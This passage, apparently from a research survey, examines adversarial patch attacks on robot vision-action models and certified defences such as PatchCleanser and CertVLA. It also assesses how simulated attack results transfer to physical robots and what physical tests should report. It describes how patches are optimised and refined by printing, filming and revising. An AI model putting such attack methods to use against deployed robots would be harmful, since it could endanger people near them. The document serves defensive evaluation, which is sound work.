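With a small $\lambda$, the patch was harmful but VPC detected it. A large $\lambda$ let the patch escape detection, but it then did little more harm than random noise. This is good evidence that VPC defends against patches that work by distorting the robot's appearance. However, both attacks only added a penalty to the largest-deviation objective, the kind of obvious construction that Carlini and Wagner distrust. Neither attack targeted the mug alone, where VPC is known to be weak.

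### Masking with a proof

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoided this contest with a method that comes with a proof. Covering a patch with a mask removes its effect, whatever pattern it contains, but the defender does not know where the patch is.

Suppose the patch measures at most 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of a 224 × 224 image. If masks of 64 × 64 pixels are placed at 33-pixel intervals in six rows and six columns, at least one mask will completely cover the patch wherever it appears.

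1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label is in the minority, adds each of the 36 masks in turn on top of the first, and classifies the results. If they all agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the image shows a dog, and a patch turns most of the labels into "cat". The copy whose mask covers the patch still gives "dog", and a second mask doesn't change the label, so "dog" passes. If another copy gives "fox" because its patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch and bring back "dog". The labels then differ, so the system discards "fox".

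The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. On ImageNet, it did so for 62.1% of test images, for a patch covering 2% of the image, and the system labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described the method as the best of its kind for images with one label.

Checking the condition requires knowing the right answer, so the 62.1% figure applies to a set of labelled test images. A working robot doesn't have the label, so it can't check whether the condition holds for the image in front of it.

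### From one label to a stream of actions

An image classifier can label two masked copies of a dog picture "dog", but a robot's model will hardly ever output exactly the same seven numbers for a movement from two masked copies of a table scene. Requiring exact agreement would therefore reject nearly every image, while a loose tolerance would let the attacker move the arm within that tolerance. As with the certificates described earlier, a guarantee for each action does not guarantee the whole task.

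Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also built the UPA-RFAS attack, adapted double masking to actions in *CertVLA*. They first ran the robot without an attack and recorded how much the action normally changes for each pair of masks, because hiding the gripper changes the action more than hiding a corner of the table. During a task, the system accepts the action from a singly masked image only if every second mask changes it by no more than a set multiple of the normal amount. One of those second masks necessarily covers the patch, so an accepted action is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch erased.

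This guarantees consistency, but it guarantees task success only if staying this close to the patch-free actions is always good enough. The patch-free action is itself computed from an image with two holes in it.

In simulation, the defended models completed 84% to 94% of tasks under patch attacks, and 62% to 94% with every action accepted. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts without a patch and 4 of 10 with one. The defence raised the latter to 6 of 10, and 3 of those successes had a certificate for the whole attempt. With ten attempts, the gain of two could easily be due to chance.

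The proof also depends on the patch's size in the image. In several of their tests, Lu and colleagues allowed for a patch 38 pixels wide. A sheet that spans 38 pixels in a wrist camera's image at 60 centimetres spans about 150 at 15 centimetres, so the guarantee would no longer hold as the hand approached.

Computation is another obstacle. With 25 masks, the system needs at least 27 runs of the model per decision and, in the worst case, about 650. At OpenVLA's six runs a second, each decision would take between 4.5 seconds and almost two minutes, unless the operator has enough hardware to run them in parallel.

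### Limits that don't rely on learned vision

A separate controller can cap the arm's speed, the force it applies and the space it may enter. Limiting speed alone greatly reduces impact energy, which grows with the square of speed. A 4-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second hits with 2 joules of energy, compared with 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed.

A robot arm needs enough distance to stop before it hits someone. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm covers 25, so the stop has to begin when they are at least 89 centimetres apart. A laser scanner can measure this gap directly, and a patch on the table does not affect the measurement.

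A rule against approaching close obstacles is better kept outside the network. Lechner and colleagues' steering network drove worse after they trained it to follow such a rule. A few lines of code could instead read the same laser scan and block "forward" when an obstacle is close, without retraining the network.

These limits don't restore the task. An arm under the DRIFT attack moves an empty gripper around within the permitted speed and space, so it exceeds no limit. A force limit also doesn't account for what the gripper is holding, and a knife can injure someone with very little force. An attacker who only wants to halt production may even be satisfied if the robot keeps stopping.

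ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, deals with this kind of protection. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application and the cell around it. Both set requirements for safe design and risk reduction, and the 2025 edition adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard is meant to prevent injury, so a robot could comply and still fail every task when a patch is in view. The standard also doesn't cover household robots.

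Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) names adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could use stable features, a detector or a separate safety controller, provided the result is appropriate to the risk.

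The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and it has not yet taken effect. In the Act's 2024 text, a robot's AI counts as high-risk mainly when it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, which included those on machinery. Safety components include any component whose failure endangers people or property. If a policy only chooses movements and a separate controller handles safety, whether the policy is covered could therefore depend on how much harm the controller's limits prevent.

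## How well simulated tests predict failures of physical robots

Operators deciding how much protection a robot needs can find plenty of failure rates, but nearly all come from simulators. A few researchers have tested attacks on physical robots, usually with far fewer attempts than in simulation. Readers can easily overestimate how many such studies exist because papers use "physical" to describe quite different tests.

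### Four tests that share a name

| Test | Does a real robot move? | Does a real camera see the alteration? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs altered in software | No | No | The iCub images of Melis and colleagues |
| Patches made from real recordings, tested in a simulator | No | No | "Physical" tables of Wang and colleagues |
| Altered camera feed on a moving robot | Yes | No | Robocurve's RoboSpoof |
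| Printed pattern or object in front of a robot | Yes | Yes | Lee and colleagues' cubes and cylinders |

In their tests on simulated images, Wang and colleagues label one set of patches "Simulation" and the other "Physical". They made the "Physical" set with the base OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robot arms, then pasted the patches into LIBERO's simulated images. The largest-deviation patch against all three position numbers has a failure rate of 100% in the "Physical" table, but the test used no physical robot. This shows that a patch made from real recordings can work on simulated images, whereas an operator needs to know whether a patch made in simulation will work on a physical robot.

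The simulated tests also made it easier for the patches to work, because the software pasted each patch at a fixed pixel position without rotating or distorting it.

Lu and colleagues use the same labels for their attack, UPA-RFAS. A patch made from simulated recordings cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, and one made from real recordings cut it to 40.25%. They tested both patches in LIBERO, so the success rates without a patch are identical in every suite.

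### Printed patches in front of real arms

Wang and colleagues also tested a printed copy of the largest-deviation patch, placing it in view of a UR10e industrial arm with a webcam fixed at shoulder height. In 100 trials, the attack succeeded slightly more than 43% of the time, compared with up to 100% in simulation. With that many trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 34% to 53%.

It isn't clear how many of these failures the patch caused, because Wang and colleagues don't give a failure rate without it. They write in the supplement that they considered only tasks the model performed successfully and excluded failure cases. The supplement lists four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright (the main text mentions three). Choosing tasks this way doesn't reduce the failure rate without the patch to zero, because a robot that has put the carrot on the plate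 once may still drop it the next time. Nobody can replay a physical attempt exactly to see how it would have gone without the patch.

If the arm normally fails 20% of the chosen tasks, the patch added 23 percentage points to the failure rate and spoiled about 29% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If the arm normally never fails, the patch spoiled 43% of attempts. The simulated figure also includes ordinary failures, but the failure rate without a patch is known for the simulation.

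An attacker could exceed the 43%, because Wang's group didn't adapt the patch further to the real set-up. An attacker with time could print a patch, film it through a similar camera, correct the colours and try again.

Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on a real robot that had to grasp, place and manipulate an object, and report that it failed every time. They repeated the trials three times and describe the result as qualitative. The true failure rate could still be as low as 66% if that means nine attempts, or 29% if it means three. Again, they don't report how often the robot failed without a patch.

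They nevertheless argue that physical attacks are harder. Real scenes have more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion than simulated ones, and a real robot smooths its trajectory and has mechanical redundancy, which can partly make up for wrong decisions. These reasons are plausible. The messier training images might explain the gap between 5.75% and 40.25% in their tables, but smoothing and redundancy can't, because the same simulated robot produced both numbers.

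Smoothing may also help less than it seems. Suppose the controller moves the arm by 80% of its previous movement plus 20% of the new command. One wrong command of 10 millimetres then produces errors of 2, 1.6, 1.28 millimetres and so on, which add up to the same 10 millimetres. The error arrives gradually, so the policy has more time to correct it. But if a patch causes the same wrong command at every step, the smoothed movement soon becomes just as wrong as the unsmoothed one.

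### The same noise on a simulated and a real rover

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) compares outcomes in simulation and reality one perturbation at a time, which none of the studies above does. It uses a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A seven-layer network turns each camera image directly into a forward speed and a turning speed.

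Their perturbation consists of up to ten circular spots of random noise, each with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, and covers less than 10% of the image. The search optimises the number, size and position of the spots, but not the pattern inside them. The method is therefore closer to a robustness test than to the optimised patches described earlier, and the researchers present it that way.

They first grouped 16,048 camera images by appearance and by the robot's movement, and took one image from each of the 51 groups. They then used *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the network's output, to find the regions that most affect the steering. The search repeatedly adds, removes, moves or resizes a spot, preferring influential regions, and measures the average change in steering:

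$$\frac{1}{51}\sum_{x}\big|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\big|.$$

Here $x$ is one of the 51 images, $\tilde x$ is the same image with the noise added, and $f$ is the turning speed that the network chooses. The search also tries to change as few pixels as possible, and it discards a candidate if another does at least as well on both goals and better on one. For example, if two candidates each change the steering by 0.2, one with 400 pixels and the other with 700, the search discards the second.

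In the Gazebo simulator, a median of 70% of the perturbations from each guided search drove the rover off the track, compared with 54% when the search didn't use the influential regions or continuously select the best candidates. Roughly three in ten of the guided perturbations left the rover on the track even though the search had selected them for their effect on steering, so a large change in steering on stored images doesn't always lead to a failure. Sohail and colleagues don't report how often the simulated rover leaves the track without noise.

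The researchers chose 60 of the 600 guided perturbations to test on the physical rover. Half had caused a failure in simulation (ten quickly, ten slowly and ten in between). The other half had seemed harmless and ranged from few altered pixels to many. The rover drove once with each perturbation.

The researchers don't explain how the noise got into the real camera's image. The spots have fixed positions in the image and would have to stay there as the rover drives, so software probably added them between the camera and the network. If so, the trials involved real movement, real light and a real camera, but didn't test whether a printed pattern would still work when photographed.

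Each perturbation had two runs in the simulator, and the researchers compared both with the single run on the robot, which gives 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons in which the simulator predicted a failure, a *precision* of 0.95. The simulator predicted 58 of the real rover's 86 failures, a *recall* of 0.67.

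The 28 missed failures are comparisons, although Sohail and colleagues describe them as perturbations. Each perturbation appears twice in the table, so the missed failures come from between 14 and 28 perturbations. By the same reasoning, the real rover failed with 43 of the 60 perturbations.

The second row matters most to anyone who wants to use a simulator to clear a robot as safe. When the simulated rover stayed on the track, the real one left it in 28 of 59 comparisons, or 47%. Because these comparisons cover only about 30 separate perturbations, the true rate might be anywhere from 30% to 64%. Even at 30%, a harmless result in simulation would give little assurance that the real rover would stay on the track.

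The recall of 0.67 also depends on how the researchers chose the 60 perturbations. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, whereas about 70% of the guided perturbations caused failures in simulation. If the rates in each row stayed the same, recall would be about 0.82 for a set with 70% simulated failures and about 0.18 for a set with 10%. In the second set, most real failures would come from the many perturbations that didn't cause failures in simulation.

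### How much of the disagreement is the simulator's fault?

The researchers suggest that the simulation may have missed failures because of differences in sensor noise, friction, lighting, camera behaviour or the rover's dynamics. A simpler possible explanation is the difference in track shape. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room to recover. The researchers use this difference to explain why the real rover usually failed sooner, but it could equally explain why the rover failed more often. If so, simulating the U-shaped track might have caught many of the missed failures. A harder physical track would also raise the precision of the predictions, since a predicted failure is more likely to occur when most perturbations cause failures.

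The definition of failure also differed between the two environments. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the real track, it failed when both front wheels had crossed the lines and the camera could no longer see the line.

Simulated and real results can also disagree by chance. If a perturbation makes the rover fail half the time in both simulation and reality, even a perfect simulator will disagree with a single real run in half of all comparisons. Repeating runs in both environments, and checking how often runs in the same environment agree, would help separate chance from a flaw in the simulator. The simulated failures here total 61, an odd number, so at least one perturbation caused a failure in one of its two simulator runs but not the other.

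To rule out an ordinary fault, Sohail and colleagues recharged the battery whenever it fell below 12 volts. After each recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two laps without noise before the trials continued. These laps show that the rover could drive the track, but not how often it would leave the track in 60 runs without noise.

### What the 0.617 correlation means

For perturbations that caused failures in both environments, the researchers also compared how long the rover ran before failing. Simulated and real failure times had a linear correlation of 0.617, so the simulated times account for about 38% (0.617²) of the variation in the real ones.

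Suppose a tester picks two of these perturbations at random and predicts that the one that causes failure sooner in simulation will also do so on the robot. If the failure times follow a bell-shaped distribution, the tester would be right about 71% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding which perturbations to try first on the robot, but it doesn't support the researchers' stronger claim that simulation preserves the order of severity.

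The reported p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ overstates the evidence. It matches a calculation with 58 pairs of failure times, which counts most of the real times twice. (The paper gives the number of perturbations as 27, but 58 matching failures need at least 29.) With 29 independent pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0004, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. It still seems likely that simulated and real failure times are related. The comparison also leaves out every failure that the simulator missed.

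### Errors in both directions

The UR10e results suggest that a simulator can overstate the danger of a patch, and the LeoRover results suggest that it can also miss failures that happen on a real track. However, the UR10e tests used an optimised printed patch, while the LeoRover tests used random noise that probably never passed through the camera lens, so the two results are not exact opposites.

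Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the *reality gap*, the differences between a simulated environment and the real one, from the *performance gap*, the resulting difference in how well the same policy does. They define the performance gap as

$$G = |J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|,$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected score. Measuring the effect of an attack requires four scores, because the robot may do worse in reality even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a robot in simulation fails 5% of the time without an attack and 30% with one, and the real robot fails 15% and 60%. The attack adds 25 points in simulation and 45 in reality, so the simulator understates it. Since the formula takes the absolute value, it would give the same gap if the simulator overstated the attack by that amount.

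The survey lists many things that simulators simplify or leave out. It doesn't cover attacks, so the effects in the right-hand column are reasoned guesses rather than measurements.

| Simplified or missing in simulation | Likely effect on a real attack |
|---|---|
| Lens flare, colour fringes, rolling shutter | Distorts a printed pattern and usually weakens it |
| Sensor noise that varies with light and movement | Can hide a fine pattern, but can also push a fragile policy into an error |
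| Slow or loose motors, falling battery voltage | Delays corrections, so errors grow further |
| Friction and the way objects deform | Makes a slightly wrong grasp more likely to slip |
| Hidden filters and rate limits in the motor controller | Soften isolated wrong commands |
| Virtual walls and emergency stops | Prevent some injuries, but may stop the task |

Most of the effects that weaken an attack act on the pattern before it reaches the network, while most of those that strengthen it leave the robot less room for error afterwards. A perturbation that software adds to the camera feed avoids those weakening effects, but the robot still has less room for error, which may partly explain why the real LeoRover failed so often.

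A better renderer won't necessarily make the predicted failure rate more accurate. If the camera model is corrected but the simulated motors are still ideal, the simulator may understate attacks that it used to overstate. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend evaluating policies on the real robot and adjusting the simulation to match. For attack tests, it would make sense to match the robot's ordinary failures before adding the adversarial patch.

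### An older argument about cars

Researchers had a similar argument about self-driving cars in 2017. Jiajun Lu and colleagues claimed in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving camera would mostly defeat altered stop signs, because the car sees the sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works in one frame tends to fail in the next. One answer was Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed turtle, which was designed to fool a classifier from many views. It showed that earlier patterns had failed partly because of how attackers made them.

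The turtle experiment didn't show how an attack would affect a moving car. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has a camera that can see a stop sign from 60 metres, and the car has to start braking at 30. At ten images a second, it has 20 chances to recognise the sign. If an attack works in each frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that it works in all 20 is only 12%. Real frames resemble one another, so the true chance would be higher, but a success rate measured on single images can still greatly exaggerate the danger.

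In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested stop-sign attacks on complete driving systems. Earlier attacks that had looked effective against the object detector did not make the car break traffic rules. An attack designed around the car's movement and the rest of its software caused violations much more often.

Both episodes are now dated and apply only partly to today's robot arms. A driving system can keep a sign it recognised a second ago in memory, while OpenVLA processes each image without using earlier ones.

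### What a physical test should report

Physical tests most often lack a proper control. They need the same no-patch and random-patch attempts as simulated tests, with the random pattern printed on the same material as the adversarial patch. These attempts should be interspersed with the attacked ones so that a draining battery or changing daylight affects all of them equally. A test of a defence also needs attempts by the defended robot without a patch. The trials of SN-TRV on a real arm, for example, left these out.

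The number of attempts determines how much the result means. Suppose a robot fails 40% of the time under attack.

| Attempts | Plausible range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17–69% |
| 30 | 25–58% |
| 100 | 31–50% |

These ranges assume independent attempts. Ten attempts from the same starting position may provide little more information than one or two. Comparing two conditions takes even more attempts. A tester needs about 110 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 25% to 43%.

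The camera's distance and angle determine how much of the image a printed patch fills. For a camera that sees 60 degrees across, a patch one metre away must be about 26 centimetres wide to fill 5% of a square image. Reports should therefore give the size of the patch and the path of the camera, or at least the range of image areas that the patch covered during an attempt.

The report should also include the camera's settings and any compression or resizing of its images. Many cameras adjust their exposure and white balance automatically, so a bright sheet can change the colours of everything around it in the image. A measured brightness for the lighting is more useful than a word like "dim". The report should also include whether the light changed during an attempt, because changing light weakened Lee and colleagues' attack more than steady light did.

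A test of a defence should include an attacker who knows about the defence and has recomputed the patch to counter it. In a physical test, the attacker should also be allowed to print, film and revise the pattern, using the same kind of camera as the robot. Testers should report how many rounds of revision the attacker had, because a defence that withstands the first print may fail against a later one.

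To check a simulator, researchers should use the same layout and definition of failure in the simulated and physical tests, and repeat the runs in each. They should also publish all four outcomes, as Sohail and colleagues did, because precision doesn't count missed failures, and their study had 28.

A failure rate counts a dropped carrot and a blow to someone's head as one failure each. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movements during successful attacks on the UR10e and warn that these endanger people, but they report no speeds, forces or distances. A test could record the arm's highest speed, the force of any contact, and how often the arm entered space reserved for people. Measuring the rate of rare dangerous movements takes many more attempts than measuring ordinary failures. If a robot makes no dangerous movements in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%.
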